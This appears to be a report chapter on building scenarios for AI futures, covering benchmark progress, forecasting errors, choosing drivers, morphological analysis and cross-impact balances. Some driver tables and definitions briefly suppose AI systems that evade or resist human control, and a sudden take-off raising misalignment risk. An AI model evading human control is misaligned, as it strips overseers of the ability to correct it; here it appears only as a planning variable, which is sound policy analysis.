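Recent tests of AI show how wrong intuitions about what is plausible can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI system was 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the score to compare with other systems. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% in a set-up with features OpenAI had designed to help it manage its working information. By either score, anyone who said in March that AI could not plausibly solve most of the puzzles within six months was wrong.

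FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, took a little longer. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) gives the best score at the test's launch in July 2025 as about 5%. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best systems. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors across FrontierMath in June 2026 and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems may have held down the early scores, but corrections alone are very unlikely to explain such a large rise.

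A planner could have expected something like this without special insight. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, often saturate within two years of release. That pattern would have been a better starting point than an impression of how hard the questions looked. Sarma and colleagues also warn that developers tune systems to do well on benchmarks and that test questions can leak into training data, so a high score may overstate what a system can do outside the test.

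Expert panels have also underestimated AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One such miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But the institute's follow-up found that both groups had also given less than even odds to the progress that occurred on three other AI tests. The four misses probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, but all four were underestimates.

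Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. These revisions show that researchers did not hold the old dates firmly, though the new dates may also be wrong.

Developers of self-driving cars made the opposite error and expected change too soon. In a 2015 talk Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that it would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. By the end of 2020 Tesla had none. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had opened a driverless taxi service to the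 public only that October, in part of the Phoenix area. Tesla's robotaxis first carried paying passengers in June 2025, in Austin, with a small number of cars and an employee in each one.

Both men had something to promote, so their optimism is less surprising than the pessimism of the institute's forecasters. But people without a product to sell can also be too optimistic. The AI Futures Project, for instance, later judged that progress in 2025 had been somewhat slower than AI 2027 described.

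The difference between the tests and the cars may come from the tasks. A benchmark has fixed questions and clear scoring, and wrong answers harm nobody, so developers can try again thousands of times. A driverless car has to handle rare situations on public roads, where one mistake can kill someone, and its makers must also satisfy regulators and passengers. A few cases cannot establish a general rule, but they give planners reason to suspect that they intuitively expect too little of AI on tests and too much of it in the real world.

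Take-Off contains both kinds of claim. Its AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, which is partly a claim about performance on tests. Many people have also lost their jobs by then, which requires employers to reorganise their work as well. An official who finds it implausible that both would happen by 2030 could keep the date for the technology and write a second version in which most of the job losses come in the mid-2030s. The employment ministry would then have several years' warning, and could test whether its retraining schemes would make good use of that time.

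## Choosing the drivers that shape AI futures

Before writing any scenarios, planners have to decide which drivers to treat separately and which to leave out. For example, an official who keeps Take-Off's date for the technology but moves its job losses to the mid-2030s is treating AI capability and employment as separate drivers. Dozens of factors could shape the future of AI, but a scenario set can vary only a few. If each factor could turn out in two ways, nine factors would give 512 combinations, and 25 would give more than 33 million (2^25).

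### Rating the factors

Planners usually list every factor they can think of and rate each one for importance and uncertainty. Factors that score high on both are called critical uncertainties, and the scenarios differ in how these turn out. Important factors that are easy to predict are the same in every scenario, and planners leave out the unimportant ones.

Suppose an employment ministry is making a plan that runs to 2030 and rates each factor from 1 to 5 for importance and for uncertainty. The number of workers who will reach pension age by then might score 4 for importance but only 1 for uncertainty, since the ministry already knows how old they are. Whether employers use AI to replace staff or to get more done with the same staff might score 5 on both, so the scenarios should vary it. The nationality of the company with the best chatbot might score 4 for uncertainty but 1 for importance,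 so the ministry can leave it out. Importance depends on the decision being made, so a security agency would give the company's nationality a much higher importance score.

Average scores can hide disagreement. If five experts rate a factor's importance as 5 and five rate it as 1, the average is 3, the same as for a factor that all ten rate as 3. Planners who look only at averages might drop the disputed factor, even though wide disagreement is a sign of the deep uncertainty that scenarios are meant to address.

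Two highly rated factors may also be nearly the same. "AI can do most office work" and "AI can do most accounting" would change together, so varying both across scenarios would add little to varying just one. Planners therefore check for independence by asking whether learning how one factor turned out would change their estimate of the other.

### Causes, effects and definitions

*Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), a scenario set from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, comes with a detailed account of how its writers chose their drivers. They began with 25 factors that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should contain. They then kept the nine they judged to be as independent of each other as possible. The published tables list only 22 of the 25 factors, including the nine.

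The nine are:

- economically useful AI agents
- automated AI research
- safeguards against misuse
- alignment methods that still work when people can no longer judge an AI system's output
- a narrow American lead over China
- a clear front-runner among developers
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run
- an escalating race between the United States and China
- a multilateral safety agreement

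Each driver has a definition that turns it into a yes-or-no question. AI research counts as automated once AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold, even if nobody uses them to do so. A clear front-runner is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, whether it is a company, a government project or an international consortium. The safety agreement must be binding, cover at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, and restrict the development of AI models above some threshold. An open-weight model counts as powerful if its training took more than 10^27 arithmetic operations.

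A fixed threshold like 10^27 operations goes out of date quickly. The think tank estimated that the largest training run of 2024 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so its threshold was only about 2.2 times higher. Its scenarios assume that the largest run initially grows 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, and even at the lowest rate the strongest models would pass the threshold within a year. A few years later, ordinary models would pass it too. A definition based on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones would last longer. Whole factors can also go out of date. The original list included the US presidential election of November 2024, whose result was known months before the project finished in April 2025.

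The think tank set aside ten factors as "upstream" because they matter mainly through their influence on the nine drivers. One is a public backlash in which more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want AI progress shut down completely. Its main effect would be to make a halt or a treaty more likely. Another is Chinese action against Taiwan that severely disrupts the supply of AI chips. A third is a sudden take-off, in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to building superintelligence in less than a month. The think tank thought this would mostly raise the chance of misalignment.

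It set aside three more as "downstream", or largely effects of other factors. One is job loss, defined as a rise in US unemployment of at least five percentage points because of AI, which it described as depending largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Another is a decisive strategic advantage, in which AI can undermine nuclear deterrence, which superintelligence would probably bring about anyway.

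Leaving out an upstream factor does no harm if all its effects pass through the drivers that remain. Planners can test this by fixing the states of those drivers and asking whether the factor would still change a decision. For example, two futures might have the same AI treaty, one signed after mass protests and the other after quiet diplomacy. An official drafting the inspection rules could probably use the same rules in both, so leaving out public backlash makes little difference to that official.

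Taiwan fails this test. The think tank itself says a disruption there could start a global economic crisis, and a finance ministry would have to plan for that whatever the state of the nine drivers. A sudden take-off also fails. Two futures could reach the same capabilities, alignment methods and balance of power, but a parliament that had three years to react could pass laws that it could not pass in a month.

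An upstream factor can also make two drivers move together. The think tank says that losing Taiwan's chips would slow the growth of computing power and make a race between the United States and China more likely. That could produce a race without automated AI research, a combination the think tank later ruled out as unrealistic. It would have been more likely to notice how this combination could arise if it had kept Taiwan as a driver. Planners can still treat a factor they set aside as a wild card.

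The nine drivers aren't fully independent either. For example, if an American company is a clear front-runner, it is at least a year ahead of every Chinese developer, so the American lead over China can't be narrow. AI drivers probably can't be completely independent, because so much depends on the same chips and few companies. Planners can still make sure each driver adds something and record which ones are linked.

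### Why the UK separated jobs from adoption

The UK Government Office for Science chose drivers it considered both highly important and highly uncertain. Its first set of scenarios, developed in 2023, had five, which its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* lists as the capability, ownership, safety and use of the leading models, plus geopolitics. For the 2026 set, the office kept these broadly the same but added labour displacement as a sixth after feedback from reviewers. It scores each driver from 1 to 5, with the following extremes for 2030.

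| Critical uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the leading systems | Many compete, and open-weight systems are about as capable as closed ones |
| Security | AI systems often evade human control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI systems act as intended, and misuse is rarer and less severe |
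| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI runs through the whole economy and has wide autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Countries still compete but agree on shared standards |

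These are the ends of the range the office considers plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI systems substantially better than today's.

In the 2023 set, labour displacement was part of adoption, which mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. Two of the new scenarios, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, both score 4 for adoption but 2 and 5 for displacement. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more and keep people involved in most tasks, so unemployment stays stable. In Take-Off, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. A ministry that knew only the adoption score couldn't tell whether to train people to work with AI or prepare for mass unemployment.

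The split also weakens the case for treating job loss as simply a result of AI capability. Augmented Growth and another UK scenario, Transformation Economy, both score 3 for capability, but the first scores 2 for displacement and the second scores 4. These scores are the office's assumptions, so they can't prove that capability and displacement vary independently in reality, but other researchers also separate them. An April 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, lists several factors behind job forecasts, including the speed of AI progress, how fast AI spreads through the economy, how well it can substitute for human labour, how well firms and workers adapt, and what the models cost.

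*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, likewise sets the pace of AI separately from how disruptive it is. In its model, workers displaced by AI must look for jobs in other occupations. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That unemployment rate depends on how quickly people find other work as well as on what AI can do, so an employment ministry should keep job loss as a driver. A group studying nuclear deterrence could reasonably leave it out.

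### Two axes and four futures

Many planners reduce the list further, to two critical uncertainties, each with two possible states. They draw these as crossing axes and write one scenario for each of the four quadrants. The consultancy Deloitte calls this method "axes of uncertainty" and acknowledges that the scenarios it produced this way don't cover every type that could emerge.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the method to describe work in 2030. One axis is AI advancement, which is either exponential or incremental. The other is workforce readiness, or whether skills suited to an AI-driven economy are widespread or limited. Exponential advancement with a ready workforce leads to Supercharged Progress, in which many occupations disappear but new ones grow quickly. If workers aren't ready, it leads to The Age of Displacement, in which firms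 automate faster than people can retrain. Incremental advancement leads to a Co-Pilot Economy if skills are widespread, with people and AI working in teams. If skills are limited, it leads to Stalled Progress, in which the gains go mostly to firms and places that already have AI expertise.

Four scenarios made this way are easy to remember and tell apart. But the diagram gives each quadrant the same space, even when some are far less likely than others. Faster AI progress leaves less time for retraining, so the two axes are probably linked. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of advancing exponentially, and the chance of widespread readiness is 10% if it does and 60% if it doesn't. Multiplying these invented figures gives the following chances.

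| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI advancement | Supercharged Progress: 5% | The Age of Displacement: 45% |
| Incremental AI advancement | Co-Pilot Economy: 30% | Stalled Progress: 20% |

The overall chance of widespread readiness is 35%. If the axes were independent, Supercharged Progress would have half that chance, 17.5%, but the link between them lowers it to 5%. The World Economic Forum relies on "a radical redesign of education and training systems" to reach this scenario, and the redesign would have to happen quickly to be done by 2030. AI tutors might speed up retraining and weaken the link, so these figures could be too pessimistic. Such an unlikely outcome may still deserve a scenario if the stakes are high enough, but a company that gives all four scenarios equal attention would spend a quarter of its planning time on one with a 5% chance.

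The method also holds constant every driver that isn't on an axis. In both of the forum's fast-progress scenarios, firms can get AI cheaply from competing suppliers. A company worried that two developers might control the best systems and raise their prices would need another scenario. An earlier World Economic Forum paper in the same series uses geoeconomics and technology as its axes. Neither pair of axes covers what happens when a trade war hits a country whose workers lack AI skills.

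Shell's planners made four scenarios from two obvious uncertainties, and its French managers could do nothing with them. A company could have the same trouble with AI scenarios made this way. The Centre for Future Generations uses two axes more cautiously. It built its five scenarios from the nine drivers, then placed them on a chart of how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, and it warns that the positions are approximate. This way, the axes help readers compare the scenarios without limiting what they can contain.

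### What the lists hold fixed

The Government Office for Science leaves the UK government's own actions out of its scenarios. Under this approach, whether something is a driver or a policy depends on who is planning. American export controls are a driver for the UK but a policy for the United States. One of the Centre for Future Generations' nine drivers is a multilateral safety agreement. European officials would help decide whether that agreement happened, so they would need to separate the EU's decisions from everyone else's.

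Holding policy fixed makes a scenario less realistic, because governments react. In Take-Off, unemployment rises above recession levels and mass protests break out. Any real British government would respond, perhaps badly. Officials should therefore read the scenario as a test of what would happen without government action, rather than as a forecast.

The same restriction affects how the scenarios treat public trust. The Government Office for Science includes trust under adoption but concedes that it could be one of the most important influences on whether people use AI, particularly if distrust leads the government to intervene. Because the scenarios exclude UK intervention, they leave out one of the main ways trust could matter. The Centre for Future Generations' 70% threshold for public backlash has a different weakness, which is that it would exclude opposition from 40% of citizens even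 if that were enough to decide an election or stop hospitals from using AI.

The UK scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used. The office accepts that this could be wrong if access is limited, or if law and habit keep employers from using it. In 2026 the office moved constraints such as chips and energy into the capability axis, because they most directly affect how fast AI improves. But a shortage of computing power could also limit use, since a country could have access to excellent AI models and still lack the data centres to run them for every firm that wants them. A planner interested in the economy might therefore make the supply of computing power a separate driver.

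Neither list includes much about the moral status of AI systems, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. The Centre for Future Generations considered a factor called perceived AI consciousness, in which at least half of Americans believe AI systems are conscious, but set it aside because it seemed mostly to affect the likelihood and details of an international agreement. Voters with this belief might also demand limits on deleting AI systems or making them work, which would force companies to change how they use them. The UK report mentions the subject once, in Take-Off, where some people argue for AI rights because they think machines are conscious.

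The public could be wrong in either direction about whether AI systems are conscious. Whether they are conscious might not affect how a scenario unfolds, but it might greatly affect how good that future is. Augmented Growth has strong security, stable employment and high international cooperation, but if the AI systems doing much of the work could suffer, it might be a terrible future. Lempert and colleagues describe this kind of deep uncertainty as disagreement over how to value outcomes. Planners can include public belief about AI consciousness as a driver, then ask how they would judge each finished scenario if that belief were true and if it were false.

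### Drivers for transformative AI

The table below lists eleven drivers as a starting point for scenarios set at the end of 2030. It draws on both selections and adds the supply of computing power, the speed of change, public trust and beliefs about moral status. It leaves out the planner's own policies. Some drivers are linked. AI that outperforms experts is more likely to replace workers, and a war over Taiwan would probably cause a chip shortage. Few planners would vary all eleven. An employment ministry might choose capability, adoption, the effect on jobs and public trust, while a security agency might keep the first two and add human control and relations between the United States and China.

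| Driver | One state | Another state | A third state, where useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the leading AI systems | They need people's help with long, open-ended work | They match most people at most cognitive tasks | They outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Speed of the largest advances | Years | Months | |
| Human control | Developers can show that their systems act as intended | Systems appear to act as intended, but nobody can confirm it | Leading systems resist human control |
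| Misuse | Defences prevent most large-scale harm | Attackers repeatedly cause large-scale harm | |
| Access to the strongest systems | One developer is at least a year ahead | Several developers compete, and open-weight models lag well behind | Open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones |
| Relations between the United States and China | A binding agreement limits dangerous AI development | They compete without war or a binding agreement | They are at war |
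| Supply of computing power | It meets most demand | Shortages limit how widely people can use AI | |
| Adoption | Firms use AI for certain tasks under close supervision | Firms throughout the economy give AI wide autonomy | |
| Effect on jobs | AI mainly helps workers | AI mainly replaces workers, and most find other jobs | AI mainly replaces workers, and many stay unemployed |
| Public trust | Most people accept AI in important services | Opposition keeps AI out of many important services | |
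| Beliefs about AI's moral status | Most people regard AI systems as tools | Whether AI systems deserve protection is a major political dispute | Most people think some AI systems deserve protection |

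## Combining drivers into consistent scenarios

The eleven drivers in the table above have two or three states each, so they allow 23,328 combinations (3^6 × 2^5). Some of these are contradictory, and many others differ only in details that wouldn't affect any decision. Planners need a way to reduce them to a handful of scenarios without defaulting to the futures they thought of first. Both the Centre for Future Generations and the UK's Government Office for Science used morphological analysis, in which planners list every combination of driver states and remove the inconsistent ones.

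### Morphological analysis step by step

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to look for new types of jet engine. In the 1990s Tom Ritchey, at Sweden's defence research agency, began adapting it to policy problems. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, explains that Ritchey reduces the number of combinations by judging whether pairs of driver states are consistent.

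The method works on almost any subject. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) used it to build ten scenarios for Earth over the next thousand years, to give astronomers a better idea of which signs of alien technology to look for. They mention that Voros had already suggested using futures methods to map the forms that contact with extraterrestrial life might take.

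Suppose an employment ministry chooses three of the eleven drivers. Its planners begin by writing the states of each driver in a column.

| Capability of the leading AI systems | Adoption | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| They need people's help with long, open-ended work | Firms use AI for certain tasks under close supervision | AI mainly helps workers |
| They match most people at most cognitive tasks | Firms throughout the economy give AI wide autonomy | AI mainly replaces workers, and most find other jobs |
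| They outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | | AI mainly replaces workers, and many stay unemployed |

A combination takes one state from each column, so this grid has 18 combinations (3 × 2 × 3). The planners then compare the states two at a time and ask whether both could be true in the same future. They might decide that AI could not leave many people unemployed if firms used it only under close supervision, or if it still needed help with long, open-ended work. Ruling out the first pair removes three combinations and ruling out the second removes two, but one combination contains both pairs, so four are removed and 14 remain.

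Finally, the planners group the remaining combinations by what they would mean for the ministry. In six of the 14, AI mainly helps workers, and the ministry would train people to use it. In another six, most displaced workers find other jobs and need help moving between occupations. The last two involve lasting unemployment, which would call for long-term income support. The ministry can now write one detailed scenario for each group. The counts don't indicate how likely each group is, because they depend on how the planners divided each driver into states. Splitting adoption into four states instead of two, for example, would change the counts but not the likelihood of lasting unemployment.

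Checking pairs of states saves a lot of work on a large grid. The full set of eleven drivers has 23,328 combinations but only 355 pairs to judge. A small grid of five drivers with two states each has 40 pairs and only 32 combinations, so checking pairs saves nothing. Planners could read through the combinations instead.

A pairwise check can also miss conflicts among three or more states. For example, a country might have enough electricity for any two of a new data centre, a new steelworks and a switch to electric heating, but not for all three. Every pair would pass the check, so planners have to look for such conflicts separately.

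### What counts as inconsistent

Neither of the two futures the ministry deleted is logically impossible. AI that needs help with long, open-ended projects could still put many people out of work if their jobs consist of short tasks, as in a call centre. The planners deleted this future because they judged it unlikely, which is a weaker reason than a contradiction.

It is easy to confuse excluding a scenario because it is impossible with excluding it because it is unlikely. Haqq-Misra and colleagues first define inconsistent scenarios as those that are "logically impossible or paradoxical", but a few lines later they describe removing scenarios with "self-contradictory, impossible, or unlikely qualities". They also leave out futures in which humanity has died out, but this is because they wanted to study technology in working societies. An extinct civilisation could leave machines that astronomers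 might detect, and they acknowledge that such remains could even be the most prominent sign of technology in the galaxy.

When a combination passes the consistency check, the planners have only failed to find a conflict in it, and it may still be impossible. Treating it as possible on that basis is the mistake Betz warns about when he objects to accepting a future as possible merely because a model produced it.

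### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations used nine yes-or-no drivers, which give 512 (2^9) possible combinations. Its team looked for pairs and triplets of answers to exclude. The table below applies the four exclusions it describes, ordered to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Excluded combination | Main reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no reliable alignment method | Alignment matters less without automated research | 384 |
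| A race between the United States and China without automated AI research | Unrealistic | 320 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy | 240 |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no multilateral agreement | Inconsistent | 210 |

The two exclusions about automated AI research overlap. Of the 512 combinations, 256 lack automated research, and only a quarter of those have both a reliable alignment method and no race, so the two exclusions together remove 192. The exclusion about open-weight models removes a quarter of the remaining combinations, and the one about the front-runner then removes an eighth of the rest.

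The think tank's team deleted combinations for being inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and often for more than one of these reasons. Without the two exclusions based on relevance, 336 combinations would remain instead of 210. The team therefore removed more than a third of the consistent and plausible combinations because it thought they mattered less to policymakers.

The team says it left out harmless open-weight models in order to keep the number of scenarios manageable and concentrate on danger, not because it considered them unlikely. The resulting scenarios suit an official who is planning for attacks, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to restrict open-weight models because none of them has these models doing little harm.

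To avoid wasting scenarios on a question that matters less when AI progress is slow, the team deleted the combinations that had neither automated research nor a reliable alignment method. Every remaining future without automated research therefore has such a method. Taken literally, this oddly implies that slow progress guarantees researchers will solve alignment. Treating the two alignment answers as the same in those futures would have shortened the list by just as much without that implication.

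The team excluded a race without automated research because they thought AI would probably not become a national security priority until it was speeding up its own development. But governments sometimes act on an expectation. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, nearly four months before physicists achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. A shortage of Taiwanese chips could also start a race early, as the previous section explained. A race without automated research may be unlikely, but it is hard to call it unrealistic.

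#### Where the definitions slip

The think tank's account gives two conflicting definitions of a narrow American lead over China. Its list of drivers defines the lead as less than a year, but its explanation of the exclusion describes it as at least a year. The exclusion makes no sense under the second definition, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China.

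The exclusion makes more sense under the original definition. An American front-runner can't have a narrow lead over China, but an international consortium could be the front-runner while American and Chinese developers stay close together behind it. That would presumably require a multilateral agreement, which explains why the exclusion applies only when there isn't one. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, the best American developer is not a year ahead of China, so someone applying the definition literally would answer yes to both questions. The exclusion would then remove every future in which China has a clear lead and there is no agreement. Those futures are consistent, and an American or European security agency would badly want to see at least one of them.

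The other slip concerns misuse. The team says it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, but the answers it lists for deletion are powerful open-weight models with inadequate safeguards, which are the futures it meant to keep. Either version removes a quarter of the combinations, so the total is still 210, but 70 of them would be different. The safeguards driver also covers only closed models and biological design tools, and good safeguards there wouldn't stop people from misusing an open-weight model.

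These slips probably did little damage to the finished scenarios, because the team chose the scenarios by discussion rather than by computer. The slips would matter more if someone fed the published rules into software.

#### Grouping the survivors

The team next sorted the 210 remaining combinations by the broad situation they described. One situation it considered essential was growing tension between the United States and China, with automated AI research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. Twenty-four combinations fit that description. The team asked whether changing another driver, such as the availability of open-weight models, would make a real difference to decision-makers. If not, it didn't give that variation its own scenario.

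This produced ten initial narratives. The team set a maximum of ten but says it did not aim for a fixed number. A group of 20 experts then commented on drafts, and the narratives changed considerably. The finished set has five scenarios, each with two endings: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off (not the British scenario of the same name).

Some of the most important differences between the endings came from outside the grid. The team first assumed that a state-backed AI race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that countries might instead settle into a long rivalry, so Arms Race now ends in either Hot War or Multipolar World. None of the nine drivers covers whether a war breaks out, and the two endings could match on all nine. The team also updated the ending of Take-off after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models. In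 the new ending, AI development is spread across more countries.

The grid gave the team a reason to consider futures it might not have thought of otherwise, but nobody could reconstruct the ten endings from the 512 combinations and the published rules. The Centre for Future Generations describes its account as a record of how it mixed structured methods with expert judgement, and says others may not be able to apply the same approach.

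### The UK's route from 32 combinations to five scenarios

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes a simpler procedure, which the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used to make its first set of scenarios in 2023. The office grouped 27 smaller uncertainties, such as the level of investment and how far people can interpret AI models, into five drivers. It then gave each driver two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations (2^5). The office calls this an "unrealistically binary simplification" and put the detail back when it wrote the scenarios.

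The team compared every outcome with every other and removed 19 combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted on these to help identify the five that were diverse and interesting enough to develop.

A vote is quick and can include more people than a small team, but it tends to favour futures that many experts already find interesting. If three biosecurity specialists see a serious danger in a combination of drivers that 30 other experts find dull, that combination will probably lose. Like average importance scores, the result doesn't show who disagreed or why.

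In the five chosen scenarios, open access to AI goes with low safety, a pattern that neither the experts nor the office may have intended. The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every driver. The two with the most open access score 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with the most tightly controlled access score 4, 5 and 4. Open access may make AI dangerous, but these scores aren't evidence that it does, because the people who chose the scenarios also chose which scores went together. A minister who compared the five could still easily draw that conclusion. A policy of restricting open models would also look good against this set, partly because the five scenarios include no future in which open models are safe.

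None of the five GO-Science scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation. GO-Science left out largely benign futures because it wanted scenarios that would challenge policy, and because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action.

The 2026 set corrects some of this. The Government Office for Science kept the same basic method but added Augmented Growth, in which security and cooperation are both strong, to balance risks and opportunities better. Take-Off also doesn't pair tight control with safety, since a few developers control the best systems and those systems are dangerous. The six drivers now give 64 combinations using only the extremes, and would give 15,625 using all five points on each scale.

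### Cross-impact balances

Morphological analysis identifies which states can exist together, but not whether they would stay together. For example, an AI race is compatible with thorough safety testing, but it gives every developer a reason to test less. *Cross-impact balances* (Weimer-Jehle, 2006) proposes a method that accounts for such pressures.

Cross-impact balance analysis starts from the same grid of drivers and states. Analysts then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other drivers. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the scores can come from published research, expert consultation or experienced estimation. The *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre that developed the method, lists energy, climate and sustainability research as typical uses. *Properties of Cross-Impact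 Balance Analysis* (2009) cites a 2001 account of an early use, in which Weimer-Jehle constructed scenarios for the liberalisation of the electricity market.

The table below gives invented scores for three AI drivers on a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Agreement | Race | Thorough tests | Rushed tests |
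|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow AI progress** | | | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Fast AI progress** | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **US–China agreement** | +2 | −2 | | | +2 | −2 |
| **US–China race** | −2 | +2 | | | −2 | +2 |
| **Thorough safety tests** | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **Rushed safety tests** | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | | |

Most of these scores assume that competition speeds up AI and leaves less time for tests. In the bottom row, which is less obvious, rushed tests slightly promote an agreement, on the assumption that they lead to accidents that frighten governments into cooperating.

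To check a scenario, analysts add up the scores that its chosen states give to each state of each driver. The scenario is consistent if every chosen state has the highest total for its driver. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, write the rule as follows, where z is the scenario, z_j is the state it contains for driver j, and θ is the total for a state:

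θ(j, z_j) ≥ θ(j, l), for every driver j and every alternative state l

One scenario combines fast progress, a race between the two countries and rushed tests. Fast progress adds 2 to the race's score and rushed tests subtract 1, for a total of +1. An agreement between the countries gets −2 from fast progress and +1 from rushed tests, for a total of −1, so the race stays in the scenario. Fast progress scores +3 against −3 for slow progress, and rushed tests outscore thorough ones by the same margin. The scenario is consistent because each of its three outcomes scores higher than the alternative.

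The scenario becomes inconsistent if thorough tests replace the rushed ones. Fast progress and the race still have the higher totals, but thorough tests get −1 from fast progress and −2 from the race, for a total of −3, against +3 for rushed tests. Developers in this future would be under constant pressure to cut their tests short, and something outside the table would have to stop them.

Only two of the eight combinations pass, though all eight would have passed a check for contradictions. The two are the race just described and the combination of slow progress, an agreement and thorough tests.

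Planners can also trace where an inconsistent combination would lead. For each driver, they switch to the state with the highest total, then recalculate and repeat. Ross and Ross explain that this process eventually settles on a single scenario or repeats a small cycle. Suppose the planners decide that accidents would alarm governments much more than they first assumed, and change the scores in the bottom row from +1 and −1 to +3 and −3. In the race scenario, an agreement now beats a race by +1 to −1, so the two countries sign one. The agreement then slows AI progress and gives developers time for thorough tests. After that, nothing changes. Only one consistent scenario is left, and the steps leading to it give the planners a plausible account of how a dangerous race could end in a treaty.

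A single judgement about how much an AI accident would alarm governments has removed one of the two consistent futures, and nobody can measure that effect. If the scores were +2 and −2, the race and the agreement would tie, and the race scenario would still be consistent because the rule allows equal totals. Analysts should therefore try several values for any score that the experts disagree about and report which scenarios remain consistent.

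Adding the scores also assumes that two weak influences equal one of twice the strength, and that each influence works the same way regardless of the others. But influences may interact. For example, an accident might make rivals more suspicious during a war but could bring them together in peacetime. The method also takes twice as many judgements as a pairwise check, because the effect of a race on testing differs from the effect of testing on a race. The eleven-driver table would need 710 scores.

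Planners who score how well the outcomes of different drivers fit together have to state why they expect those outcomes to occur together. Someone who disagrees with a scenario can point to the score they would change, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Both are harder when a team chooses scenarios by discussion or vote.

### Does pruning remove the surprises?

Planners use scenarios to prepare for futures they would otherwise overlook, but a consistency check removes the combinations that seem strangest to them. The employment ministry deleted a future in which AI still needs help with long tasks, firms throughout the economy give it wide autonomy anyway, and many people stay unemployed. This could happen if mediocre AI were cheap enough. Customers would get worse service, the economy would grow too slowly to create many new jobs, and there would be little extra wealth for income support.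 The ministry would have no plan for what may be the hardest future on its grid.

Voros's classes lead to the same problem. A consistency check relies on how planners think the world works today, so a careful check can keep the plausible futures but remove most of the merely possible and preposterous ones.

Cross-impact balances can also rule out futures that people hope for. Many people would like AI to improve quickly under an international agreement, with thorough tests. That combination is inconsistent on the scores above, because the agreement and the tests both slow progress, and fast progress undermines the agreement. If the ministry's colleagues in the foreign office kept only the consistent scenarios, they would never examine how to bring about the future they preferred. They could at least see from the scores that they would need an agreement that restricted dangerous systems without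 slowing the rest, and some way to stop fast progress from tempting either country to leave.

Planners have to discard some combinations, because nobody can prepare for 23,328 futures or even read them all. They can safely delete any that contradict themselves, since these can't happen and so can't surprise anyone. The objection to discarding combinations is strong only when planners removed them because they seemed unlikely or unimportant.

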